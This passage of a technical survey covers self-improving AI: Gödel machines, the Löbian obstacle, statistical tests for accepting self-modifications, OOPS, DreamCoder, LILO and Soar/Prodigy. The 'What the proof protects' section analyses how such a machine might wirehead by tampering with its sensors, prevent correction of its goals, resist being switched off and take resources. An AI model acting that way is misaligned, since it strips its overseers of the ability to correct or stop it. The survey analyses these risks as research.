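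If the searcher would never reach B within the machine's lifetime, rewrite A counts as globally optimal, even though B would have earned 4,500 units from step 100. Optimality therefore depends on the utility function, the axioms, the available time and memory, and the machine's searcher. It also applies only to changes the machine makes, so a machine that never finds a proof, and therefore never changes, also satisfies the theorem.

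The argument works only if the axioms are true as well as consistent. An axiom that gives the wrong reward for pressing a button may not contradict any other axiom, but it can still lead to a proof that the machine should press the button for ever.

### A subroutine that runs twice as fast

A proof only has to show which of the two utilities is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Making the change takes negligible time compared with the machine's lifetime, so it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without knowing how much reward the machine will receive.

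Suppose the subroutine takes up 20% of the machine's time, the machine has 10^12 steps left, and installing the faster version takes a million steps. The faster version saves 10% of the remaining time, or 100 billion steps. The change would save more steps than it uses even if the machine had only a little over 10 million steps left.

The proof must still show that the new version gives the same output as the old one on every input it will meet, and takes at most half as many steps. It must also show that the rewrite leaves the rest of the code working and that the machine has a good use for the time it saves. Programmers know how to prove the claims about output and speed for small routines. The value of the saved time is harder to prove, because it depends on what the machine does for as long as it runs.

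This calculation leaves out the time spent finding the proof, because that time has already passed when the machine compares the two options and the target theorem covers only the future. A machine could spend nearly all its life searching and then make a provably optimal change that saves it a few seconds.

### Does self-modification remove the huge constants?

A Gödel machine's searcher is part of the code that its axioms describe, so the machine can prove theorems about the searcher and rewrite it. Schmidhuber argued that the older methods, whose search procedures are fixed, will always have constant slowdowns, typically far greater than 10^1000, while a Gödel machine can find and remove any slowdown it can prove avoidable.

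The original searcher has to find the first useful proof without that advantage. In the same language of 64 instructions, a technique of ten instructions has a probability of 2^(−60). If it needs 1,000 steps, the search may take about 2.4 × 10^21 steps, or 75,000 years at a billion steps per second. Ten instructions is very little for a program that has to prove something about an entire machine. The first proof may also bring only a small improvement, so the next search would take nearly as long.

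Schmidhuber does describe a case with a short proof, in which the solver is AIXItl, which has a very long setup phase, and the environment gives the maximum reward for repeatedly pressing a lever. Simple axioms about the lever allow a short proof that the machine should interrupt the setup and start pressing. The example is correct, but the search is short because the designers have put nearly the whole answer into the axioms. Schmidhuber ended his paper by asking which generally useful theorems, in effect domain knowledge about proofs, a practical machine should start with so that it need not prove them from scratch.

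Michael Zhang, a PhD student at Toronto, objected that assuming a searcher able to compute the expected utility "almost feels like cheating", but the subroutine example shows that the searcher does not need to compute it. Zhang argues more convincingly that the searcher is the crucial, hard component and the solver is little more than a starting point, so building a useful Gödel machine would be as hard as building a general AI by some other route.

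### Improvements without a proof

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine may therefore miss some useful rewrites because they can't be proved useful. It may also miss others because the proofs are too long for it to find.

No automatic test can avoid this loss without accepting some bad changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no program that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Suppose such a test existed and the current program scored 0. Someone could write a candidate that runs the test on itself, then outputs a bad answer if the test accepts it and a good answer if the test rejects it. The test would be wrong either way, because it would either accept a candidate that is no improvement or reject one that is.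 A test that uses random numbers and errs at most a third of the time is impossible for the same reason. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical tools are classical and that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which rules out general tests of what programs do. A Gödel machine with true axioms accepts no bad changes, so it must miss some good ones.

Schmidhuber thought this limit should not worry anyone, because people cannot do much about an improvement without a proof either. That is unconvincing, since engineers routinely adopt changes they have tested but not proved. In principle, a Gödel machine can use test results too. If its axioms include a prior probability for how well untested programs perform, a thousand successful trials can support a proof that a new program has a higher expected reward than the current one. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025)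 agree in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that uncertainty does not rule out formal proof. They see the practical difficulty as obtaining a suitable formal model of a complex learning system and then a proof about it.

### Attempts at implementation

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on building an actual Gödel machine and presented designs in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011). Steunebrink still described the construction as ongoing in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was consulting on the project with researchers at MIRI, a non-profit that studied the safety of self-improving AI.

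The programming language was part of the problem. Steunebrink explained that programmers once wrote self-modifying code to save memory, but mostly gave it up because it led to errors. Modern languages hide a program's internals, which makes ordinary software safer but hinders a machine that must inspect and rewrite itself. He hoped that automated reasoning had matured enough for the machine to decide on its own modifications. Nobody appears to have published a full Gödel machine that improved itself substantially after finding its own proof.

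*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) claims to extend the Gödel machine's optimality guarantee to a program built around a language model that can inspect itself. The guarantee still covers only changes that follow a certified proof of the target theorem. A language model might be much better than blind search at suggesting proofs, but the program's equivalence to a Gödel machine doesn't show that the model would find the proof it needs.

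### What the proof protects

A Gödel machine may change its utility function only if it can prove that the change is good by the old one. It would therefore reject a new utility function that merely gave it imaginary rewards. This rule preserves the machine's goals in most cases, but not all. If its owner offered it ten times as much computing power for adopting a slightly different goal, the change might score higher by the old utility function.

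The proof requirement preserves the formula even if it doesn't match what the designers meant. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A machine that could produce this input by tampering with its sensors might prove that it should do so, which is the wireheading problem again. The designers could not easily correct their mistake. Following a corrected formula will usually lead to worse results by the old one, so the machine could not prove that the correction was useful, and might even prove that it should prevent it.

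Schmidhuber's formula counts rewards until the end of the machine's life and allows for actions that extend that life, so being switched off would usually lower the machine's utility. He imagined a machine with a life of 100 years that spends ten of them building faster hardware from the resources around it. If it receives no reward during those ten years, its total reward still increases if the new hardware raises its rate of reward by more than about 11%. The proof requirement doesn't limit which resources the machine takes, unless the utility function penalizes taking them.

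The proofs are reliable only if the axioms are true. If the axioms contradict one another, every statement has a proof, including the target theorem for a rewrite that breaks the machine. Hardware can also behave differently from its description in the axioms, for example when a fault flips a bit in memory. Schmidhuber suggested probabilistic axioms for this reason, but a target theorem is then true only with some probability.

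The machine may also delete its own proof searcher. Schmidhuber expected this in "uninteresting" environments, where the highest reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible and searching only wastes time. The deletion is right if the axioms are right, but if they are wrong, the machine has removed the component that could have replaced its behaviour with something better.

### The Löbian obstacle

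People asked Schmidhuber what prevents a later self-change from being destructive. He answered that the machine must prove the first change good for all the later changes that follow from it. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with proofs of this kind. It is known as the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose a machine and its planned successor both reason in a formal system T, and each acts only when it has a proof in T that the action serves its goal. The machine tries to prove in T that building the successor is safe.

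1. The machine cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. The successor is useful because it will find actions that the machine has not found.
2. It can prove that whenever the successor takes an action b, T contains a proof of the statement "b serves the goal".
3. To conclude that b really serves the goal, it needs a further step, from "T proves this statement" to "this statement is true".
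4. According to Löb's theorem, T can prove that step for a given statement only if T can already prove the statement itself.

The machine can therefore rely on the successor only for actions that T can already prove are good. The fact that the successor has a proof does not help. A general rule that whatever T proves is true would solve the problem, but no consistent T can prove this rule about itself.

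Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X is true". Adding the axiom "X is false" to T gives a larger system that proves that T does not prove X. This is equivalent to proving the larger system's own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem the larger system is inconsistent. The added axiom therefore contradicts T, which means T proves X.

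The obstacle blocks only some rewrites. The target theorem compares two futures, and if the machine can show that both contain the same later rewrites at the same times, it doesn't have to prove that those rewrites are good. A rewrite that abandons proof search also leaves fewer proofs to trust. But a faster proof searcher would carry out later rewrites sooner and have time for more of them, which helps only if those rewrites are good, and T cannot prove that in general. Schmidhuber's example of a faster subroutine runs into this problem unless the machine keeps the searcher's original timetable and gives the saved time to the solver.

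A limited lifetime helps somewhat, since the successor can then find only proofs of limited length. Ordinary arithmetic can prove that all its own proofs up to any fixed length are correct, but that proof gets longer as the limit rises. The machine would have difficulty approving a successor that uses proofs much longer than the machine itself can write.

One way around the obstacle is to give the machine a stronger system than its successor has, such as T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. The machine can then accept a successor that uses T alone. But that successor needs a still weaker system for its own successor, so a machine with ten levels of trust can pass through only ten generations. Another way is for the designers to vouch for the proof checker and forbid the machine to change it. This may be the most practical solution, but it gives up the fully modifiable software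 that distinguishes a Gödel machine from AIXItl.

An agent could also reason with probabilities instead of requiring certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to such agents. Armstrong did not show that they keep their properties from one generation to the next. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes "tiling" as the pattern in which an agent creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

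The obstacle is safer than the opposite failure because it makes the machine refuse good changes, not accept bad ones. But a designer who tried to remove it by adding "whatever this system proves is true" to the machine's own axioms would make them inconsistent. The machine could then prove that any rewrite was justified, including harmful ones.

### Statistical confidence in place of proof

In 2025 and 2026 several groups still required a system to justify each change, but accepted statistical evidence instead of a proof. A higher test score alone is weak evidence when a system tries many changes. If it tests 100 useless changes and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) also argues that a gain on validation data is not enough if the set of programs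 the agent could turn itself into keeps growing relative to the data.

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues limits the risk that the machine ever accepts a change that is not an improvement. The designers choose an error budget δ, such as 5%, and test number k gets δ/(k(k+1)). With a 5% budget, the probability of wrongly accepting a change is at most 2.5% in the first test, 0.83% in the second and 0.045% in the tenth. These shares never add up to more than δ, so the total risk is at most 5%, no matter how many changes the machine tests. For this limit to hold, the system must fix each candidate before drawing the evidence for its test, and the sampling must be valid each time.

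This guarantee is much weaker than Schmidhuber's because it covers only the average score on a stated test, not the machine's whole future, and does not limit rare disasters. Wu and colleagues also place the evaluator, the test data, the acceptance rule and the record of the budget in a layer that the system cannot change, which is the kind of fixed part Schmidhuber set out to remove.

Small improvements require a lot of evidence. By a standard formula that Wu and colleagues give, about 2,400 paired comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a ten-point improvement on the first test. A one-point improvement takes about 236,000, or 368,000 if it comes up on the tenth test. Other tests can require fewer comparisons, but smaller improvements generally still need more than larger ones.

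Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated histories in which a program adjusted its settings for numerical integration. When the program accepted any change that did well in a brief trial, 76.5% of the histories included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the Statistical Gödel Machine, none did, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but the method needed nearly nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test on each change, with no lifetime error budget, also made no errors and reached the same success rate with slightly fewer comparisons. In a separate set of simulations, the lifetime budget reduced the share of histories with errors from 3.35–3.95% to 0.2% or less. However, nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that made no difference, and the stricter rule rejected enough good changes to lower the final score.

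Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The system accepted one retrained version, which gained about 12 points, and rejected the next, which had looked 0.4 points better in development but showed no gain on 25,000 fresh comparisons. This test shows that the procedure runs, but two decisions are too few to tell how often it makes mistakes. In a revised version of the paper, they no longer count several earlier results as certified improvements, because the recorded evidence does not support them.

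Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, chose a looser standard. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, so a few errors are tolerable if the system also accepts many good changes. They tested it on systems that rewrote their own scaffold, the code around a language model, such as its prompts, memory and workflow. The tests used two language models, two question-answering benchmarks, one programming benchmark and 30 rounds of proposed changes. The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and benchmark.

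| Rule for accepting a change | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were not improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Any higher validation score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE, which limits the error in each round | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0.0 | none accepted |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes in total across all runs, because about 200 validation examples rarely gave them enough evidence. TRUST gained the most on average, but only 1.2 points more than the rule that accepted any higher score, and that rule did better than TRUST in two of the six combinations. Bad changes were common in these tests but seldom did much harm, because later good changes made up for them. Later improvements would not make up for a change that disabled a safeguard.

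The guarantee TRUST offered was also looser than its results suggest. Gao and colleagues set the limit at 30% and counted a change as unacceptable only if it lowered the true score by at least ten points. A change that lowered the score by nine points was allowed, and so was a series of such changes. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same validation examples, and they have no method for determining from data how large this correction should be.

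Even perfect statistics would guard only against a drop in the score that the system measures. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. The same could happen to a coding agent if every test stopped after an hour and each update helped the agent solve more tasks within that hour but added a fault that appeared on the second day.

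## OOPS and DreamCoder: reusing earlier solutions in program search

Levin search learns nothing from the problems it solves, and Solomonoff's remedy was to let new programs call old solutions. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2002) turned this idea into a complete method, OOPS, which keeps universal search and adds a memory of earlier solutions. DreamCoder, a later system, learns a library of routines and a neural network that guides the search, but it offers no guarantee comparable to that of OOPS.

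### What a stored routine saves

Levin search gives an n-bit program one step in every 2^n. If a stored routine shortens a 20-bit program to 8 bits, including the bits needed to name the routine, the program's share rises from one step in 1,048,576 to one in 256, and the search finds it 4,096 times faster. For a program that runs for 1,000 steps, the bound on search time falls from about 1.05 billion steps to 256,000.

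However, each stored routine also adds an option at every point where the search chooses an instruction. In a language with 16 equally likely instructions, each instruction takes 4 bits, so a 20-bit program has five of them. A routine that replaces four of the five leaves a program of two instructions. With 17 options at each point, there are 17^2, or 289, programs of that length to try instead of 256, so the routine shrinks the search by a factor of about 3,630 instead of 4,096. Programs that don't use the routine become harder to find, because the number of five-instruction programs rises from 1.05 million to 1.42 million.

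The loss is small for one routine but grows as more are stored. With 1,008 stored routines, the search has 1,024 options at each point. Since 1,024^2 is 1,048,576, the two-instruction program now takes as long to find as the five-instruction program did at the start. A five-instruction program that uses nothing from the library takes about a billion times as long as before. A system that stores solutions therefore has to be selective about what it stores, or it needs some way to tell which routines suit the current problem. Systems that learn rules from solved problems face the same difficulty.

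### How OOPS works

OOPS solves a series of tasks in a given order. Whenever it finds a program that works, it freezes the program in memory. Later programs cannot change frozen code, but they can call it, or copy it and edit the copy. To find one program that solves every task so far, OOPS handles task n as follows:

1. Set a time limit T of 2 steps.
2. Spend up to half of T on programs that begin with the most recent successful program, and test them only on task n.
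3. Spend up to half of T on entirely new programs, and test them on all the tasks from 1 to n.
4. If neither search succeeds, double T and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, freeze the program that worked and go on to the next task.

Within each half, every program gets time in proportion to its probability, as in Levin search.

OOPS needs to test extensions of its latest program only on the new task. It runs a program while writing it, and adds an instruction only when execution reaches the end of the existing code. On the earlier tasks, the old code finishes before reaching that point, so instructions added there can't affect the results.

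The beginning of a program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it. OOPS can therefore discover better ways to search during an ordinary search. The even split of the time, the doubling rule and the test for a correct solution are fixed.

An earlier, simpler learning method from Schmidhuber and colleagues raised the probability of programs that had worked and lowered that of the others, so a solution to one problem could slow the search for the next. In OOPS, frozen code doesn't lower the probability of any program that could run without it. The store still becomes harder to use as it grows, because a program has to calculate the address of the code it uses, and higher addresses generally take more instructions to calculate. Schmidhuber expected that much of the stored knowledge would eventually be about how to find and use the rest.

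### Bias-optimality and the factor of 8

OOPS comes with a guarantee that depends on its bias, the probability P(p) it gives each program p in advance. Let t(p) be the time it takes to create, run and test p. A searcher is n-bias-optimal if, for any total search time T_max, it solves every problem that has a solution p with

t(p) ≤ P(p) × T_max / n.

If n is 1, the searcher is called bias-optimal, and no candidate takes up a larger fraction of the total search time than its probability. Suppose a solution has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and takes 50 steps. A bias-optimal searcher solves the problem within 50,000 steps, and an 8-bias-optimal searcher within 400,000.

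Schmidhuber showed that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal, apart from hardware overheads. The 8 is the product of three factors of 2. The first comes from reserving half the time for extensions of the latest program. The second comes from repeatedly doubling the time limit, because the length of the search isn't known in advance. The third comes from restoring the computer's memory after each test, which takes about as long as the test itself. With hardware overheads included, he expected the slowdown factor on ordinary computers to stay below about 100.

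This is a strong result about how to divide up search time, but it doesn't guarantee that the bias is good. If the designer's instructions make the solution improbable, OOPS will take a very long time, and so will any other searcher with the same bias. Search time also still grows exponentially with program length. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the physical limits of computation, might find an additional 200-bit program within a minute, but that 300-bit programs would remain out of reach for centuries.

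### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks, but a very short program can produce all of them. The program calls itself to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then calls itself again to move the n − 1 disks on top of it.

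Schmidhuber gave OOPS a language of 73 instructions, a few of them specific to the tasks, and raised the probabilities of some that he expected to be useful. Even with this help, OOPS could not get beyond three disks in a week on a personal computer when it started directly on the Hanoi puzzle. He therefore gave it 30 easier tasks first. In task n, it had to find a program that could write n 1s followed by n 2s and also solve all the smaller cases. He followed these with 30 Hanoi tasks, from one disk to 30.

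OOPS solved the first five easy tasks by repeatedly adding code to a clumsy program. At the sixth, starting again was quicker, and the search found a short recursive program that worked for every n. This took about 0.3 days, and the other 24 tasks then took 20 milliseconds. About three days into the run, OOPS found a ten-instruction program for three disks that turned out to solve the puzzle for any number of disks. OOPS took about four days to complete all 60 tasks and tested 94 billion program beginnings.

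The Hanoi program doesn't call the earlier solution but uses its first three instructions to raise the probabilities of the instructions in that solution, including those for defining and calling a procedure. This makes the other seven instructions, which solve the puzzle, much more likely. Schmidhuber calculated a probability of 9.3 × 10^−11 for the complete program. Without the earlier solution, those seven instructions alone had a probability of 4.5 × 10^−14, about 2,000 times lower. He estimated the gain at "a factor of 1000 or so", reducing several years of search to a few days.

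Schmidhuber observed the four-day run and the failed week, but he calculated the thousandfold gain, which applies to a single series of tasks that he chose in the hope of teaching recursion. He also calculated how much a designer could help with hindsight. If the language contained only the seven essential instructions, the solution would have a probability of 1.2 × 10^−6, some 13,000 times higher than after the training tasks. A person's domain knowledge would therefore have saved far more search here than the system's own experience did, but the reduced language could no longer express every program.

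*The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes OOPS as the first general system to learn a solver for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with any number of disks. But someone has to give OOPS a good series of tasks, because it doesn't invent easier ones for itself. Solving a badly chosen series can take longer than solving the final task alone.

### DreamCoder

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, presented a system that decides which parts of its solutions are worth storing. It receives tasks as examples, such as a few lists of numbers with their sorted versions, and looks for programs that reproduce them. It repeats a cycle of three phases:

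- **Waking.** The system searches for a program that solves each task. It tries programs in the order of probability that its neural network gives them, and keeps up to five solutions per task.
- **Abstraction.** It rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms and looks for fragments they have in common. It adds a fragment to the library if this reduces the total length of the library and the solutions.
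- **Dreaming.** It combines library routines into random programs, runs them to produce new tasks, and solves those tasks. It then trains the network to predict solutions, half from these invented tasks and half from real ones.

If a fragment takes 30 bits to store and shortens each program that uses it by 12 bits, DreamCoder would add it to the library only if at least three programs used it, since two uses would save 24 bits and three would save 36. In one case, DreamCoder had written one program that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted one from every number. By rewriting both, it found a common routine that applies any operation to every item, which programmers call "map". There were about 10^14 ways to rewrite the two programs, and DreamCoder could represent these rewrites in a structure of about a million parts.

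Ellis and colleagues describe the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of likely options at each point. A library reduces depth but increases breadth, and the network brings breadth back down. In the earlier example, a network that narrowed the 1,024 options at each point to 16, including the correct one, would leave 16^2, or 256, programs to try.

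Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains: list processing, text editing, text patterns, line drawings, block towers, curve fitting, recursive programming and physical laws. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards. The best program in the competition had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% under the same conditions.

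DreamCoder also learned to sort lists, finding a program of five library calls in under ten minutes. The same program needs 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it. In physics, DreamCoder learned 93% of 60 laws and identities. It first built routines for vectors, then a general inverse-square law that applied to both gravity and electric charge. But the examples were numbers that obeyed the laws, which made the task much easier than discovering a law from noisy measurements.

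Comparisons with reduced versions of DreamCoder are good evidence that both kinds of learning contributed. In drawing and tower building, the full system solved nearly all the test tasks, and no version lacking the library or the network solved more than 60%. The learning took a lot of computation. DreamCoder needed about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming problems from a minimal set of instructions.

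### Libraries for language models

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamCoder took more than two months of processor time for a single domain. DreamCoder spent much of that time discovering things that programmers already know, many of which a language model also learns from training on code. The LILO system uses OpenAI's Codex model alongside a DreamCoder-style search to propose programs. A separate program compresses the solutions into library routines, and another language model names and describes each routine.

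The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs.

| System | String editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder variant | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Language model and unnamed library | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model and named library | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
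| LILO (language model, search and named library) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

LILO did best in every domain, but its library contributed less than this suggests. A language model with the same kind of search and no library scored within half a point of LILO in two domains. In drawing, the difference was 11 points, but LILO's results there varied widely between runs. Without the search, adding the library made the language model perform worse. Codex did badly with routines that had labels like "fn_42", and giving them names and descriptions recovered only part of the loss.

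The library helped much more when little other knowledge guided the search. Grand and colleagues also ran a search without a language model on the drawing tasks. It solved 0.9% of them with the basic instructions, 30.6% with DreamCoder's library and 41.1% with LILO's.

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two mathematics systems with reported gains in score: LEGO-Prover, which stores lemmas for formal proofs, and TroVE, which stores Python functions. Both hardly ever reused what they had stored. Tests that removed parts of the systems suggested that most of the gain came from correcting failed attempts and comparing several answers to the same problem. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), the same researchers found no direct reuse of lemmas in LEGO-Prover, and evidence that it did not adapt old lemmas to new proofs.

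A higher score after adding a library is therefore weak evidence that the library helped. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues want researchers to check whether a system uses its stored routines, and to give the system without a library the same amount of computation. Newer models may make better use of a library than these did, but researchers would need the same checks to show it.

### How much past data can help

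Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, asked how far past data can speed up a universal solver at best. Let ℓ(h) be the length in bits of a solution h under the solver's initial probabilities, and ℓ(h|D) its length after the solver has learned from data D. Then

log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D).

The right-hand side is the information the data provide about the solution. In the earlier example, it is 20 − 8 = 12 bits, which gives the gain of 4,096. A ten-bit hint in a prompt can make the search 1,024 times faster. The difference can also be negative. If learning makes the right solution three bits longer, the search takes eight times as long.

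Achille and Soatto then derive a limit on the speed-up. If old and new solutions are independent samples from the same source, the old ones can help only by revealing what the source is like. The logarithm of the speed-up therefore cannot exceed the length of the shortest program that describes the source. If that program is 12 bits long, the speed-up is at most about 4,096-fold, however many solutions the system has seen. A universal solver has little to learn from a simple source, because it would soon find the pattern without any data.

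The limit is hard to apply to real systems. No general method can calculate the length of the shortest description, and the limit for a source of only 100 bits is a speed-up of about 10^30. Achille and Soatto think human writing behaves differently from a simple source. They assume a version of Hilberg's law, an empirical pattern in which the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of text keeps growing with their length. The achievable speed-up then increases with the length of the solution, so hard problems benefit most from learning. This result depends on that assumption, and the whole analysis requires a reliable way to check answers.

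The analysis also implies that a system benefits from learning heuristics only if its computation time is limited or penalized. If time is unlimited and only correct answers are rewarded, the system can get a perfect score by brute force. Achille and Soatto warn that larger models with more computing power could come to rely on brute force, and suggest subtracting a time penalty from the reward. They support the warning with a theoretical argument, not with measurements of trained models.

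### Inspecting a library

A library of routines is easier to inspect than the weights of a neural network. DreamCoder's sorting program amounts to "take the largest number, then the second largest, and so on", and a reviewer can check each routine it calls. But Grand and colleagues note that reading DreamCoder's routines takes expertise in both the domain and its programming notation. LILO's descriptions help, but some were wrong, and the language model sometimes applied a statement that was true of one routine to another where it was false. A reviewer who trusted a wrong description would misunderstand what the code did.

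A fault in a stored routine also affects every program built on it. DreamCoder's sorting program uses a routine for the nth largest number, which uses one for the maximum. Suppose the maximum routine starts from zero and keeps any larger number. If all the training lists contain positive numbers, it passes every test, but it returns zero for a list of negative ones. The nth-largest routine and the sorting program would fail on such lists, even if their own code had no mistakes.

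Correcting a faulty routine would repair every program that calls it. OOPS cannot do this because its frozen code never changes, but it can write a new program that avoids the fault if a later task exposes it. LILO can drop a poor routine because it rebuilds its library from the basic instructions in every round. But it keeps routines because they shorten past solutions, and a faulty routine can shorten them as much as a correct one.

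## Soar and Prodigy: rules learned from solved problems, and their cost

Soar and Prodigy are general problem solvers from the 1980s that stored rules for deciding what to do next, whereas OOPS and DreamCoder store pieces of programs. Each rule lets the system skip a search it has done before, but the system has to keep checking whether the rule applies, and usually it doesn't. Researchers found that this checking could make a system slower overall, even when every rule it had learned was correct.

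### Chunking in Soar

Soar treats every task as a search through states, such as the positions in a puzzle, with operators that change one state into another. Its long-term memory consists of if-then rules. At each step, every rule whose conditions match the current situation fires and adds information, such as a preference for one operator over another. A fixed procedure then decides based on these preferences.

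Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, described how the system learns when its rules are not enough:

1. Soar reaches an impasse, which means its rules don't settle what to do next. For example, three operators may be possible with nothing to favour any of them.
2. It creates a subgoal, which is to resolve the impasse.
3. It searches for the missing information. If it reaches another impasse on the way, it creates a further subgoal inside the first.
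4. When the search succeeds, Soar stores a new rule, called a chunk. The rule's conditions are facts that held before the subgoal and that the search used. Its action is the result of the search.

The next time those conditions hold, the chunk supplies the result at once and no impasse occurs.

Laird and colleagues traced this process in the Eight Puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one empty cell in a three-by-three frame. In their example, Soar first has to get the empty cell into the centre. The cell starts at the left of the middle row, so Soar can slide the 8 left from the centre, the 7 up or the 2 down. Soar has no rule for choosing among these moves. In the subgoal, it tries the 8, finds that the empty cell is now in the centre, and returns a preference for that move. The rule it learns, simplified, is to choose a move that puts the empty cell where the goal requires it. The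 search took nine decisions, and would have taken longer if Soar had tried a wrong move first. Soar can skip all nine when the situation recurs.

A chunk is more useful if it leaves out irrelevant conditions. Suppose facts A to F hold before the subgoal. During the search, Soar derives G from A and B, H from C and D, I from E and F, and the result J from H and I. By 1990, Soar worked backwards from J and stored "if C, D, E and F, then J". The 1985 version kept every fact from before the subgoal that the rules had matched during it, so its chunk would also have required A and B and applied less often.

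Laird and colleagues also used chunking to learn macro-operators, which Richard Korf had studied in the same puzzle. A macro-operator is a stored sequence of moves that the solver treats as a single move. It is useful because placing one tile may require moving others that are already in position, as when the solver has to move tile 2 again to get tile 3 in. Each macro-operator moves one tile from a particular cell to its correct place and returns the earlier tiles to theirs. The empty cell can start in eight wrong positions, tile 1 in seven, tile 2 in six, and so on down to two for tile 6, after which the last two tiles are already correct. A table of 35 sequences is therefore enough to solve all 181,440 solvable arrangements without search, though often not by the shortest route.

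### Explanation-based learning in Prodigy

Chunking is a form of explanation-based learning, in which a system works out why one example succeeded and keeps only what the explanation needs. In an example from the lecture notes *Explanation-Based Learning (EBL)*, a system is given the facts that John is human, happy and male, and the general rules that happy people are nice, humans are animate, animate beings know themselves, and anyone who knows a nice person likes that person. From these it can prove that John likes himself. The proof doesn't use the fact that John is male, so the system can store the rule that any happy human likes himself or herself.

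The system can learn the rule from one example because it already has a theory of the domain. The rule adds no new conclusions, since the system could already prove the same thing about any happy human, but it shortens the proof from four steps to one. If time is limited, the extra speed may let the system solve problems it previously could not finish.

Prodigy, a planning system, applied this method to its own decisions, learning control rules that select, reject or prefer options during a search. Minton and Carbonell explain in *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules* that it learned from solutions, failures and conflicts between goals, using theories of both the domain and the problem solver itself. *Learning Search Control Rules with EBL* shows a typical rejection rule from a different planner. If an object must be both polished and cylindrical at some point in the plan, and it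 wasn't polished at the start, the rule rejects rolling as a way to make it cylindrical.

Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, summarised Steven Minton's experiments with Prodigy on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling a workshop. The learned rules made the planner two to three times as fast, close to the speedup from hand-written rules. They outperformed learned macro-operators in two of the three domains. Most of the useful rules came from failures or conflicts between goals.

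Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, argued that the method depends on nonrecursive explanations, which don't repeat the same step an indefinite number of times. A recursive explanation, such as one of how to unstack a tower of three blocks, may yield a rule that fits only towers of three. Explanations of failure are less often recursive. He also predicted from his theory that a program called STATIC, which analyses the problem description in advance, could match Prodigy's learning in some cases without experience, because the description already contained the knowledge.

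Zito-Wolf found the experiments convincing but pointed out that the domains were simple and the training problems became harder gradually, which suited the learner. Because search trees grow exponentially, a rule that removes options at every step should save more search as problems grow. The results showed a consistent speed-up but didn't clearly show this growing advantage.

### The utility problem

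A planner may check a control rule at every point in its search, whether or not the rule applies. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, argued that a rule is useful only if its total benefits outweigh the total cost of checking it. The failure of many correct rules to meet this condition became known as the utility problem. Minton's measure of a rule's worth is

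utility = (average saving × application frequency) − average match cost.

The average saving is the time the rule saves when it applies. The application frequency is the probability that it applies when the planner checks it, and the match cost is the time the check takes.

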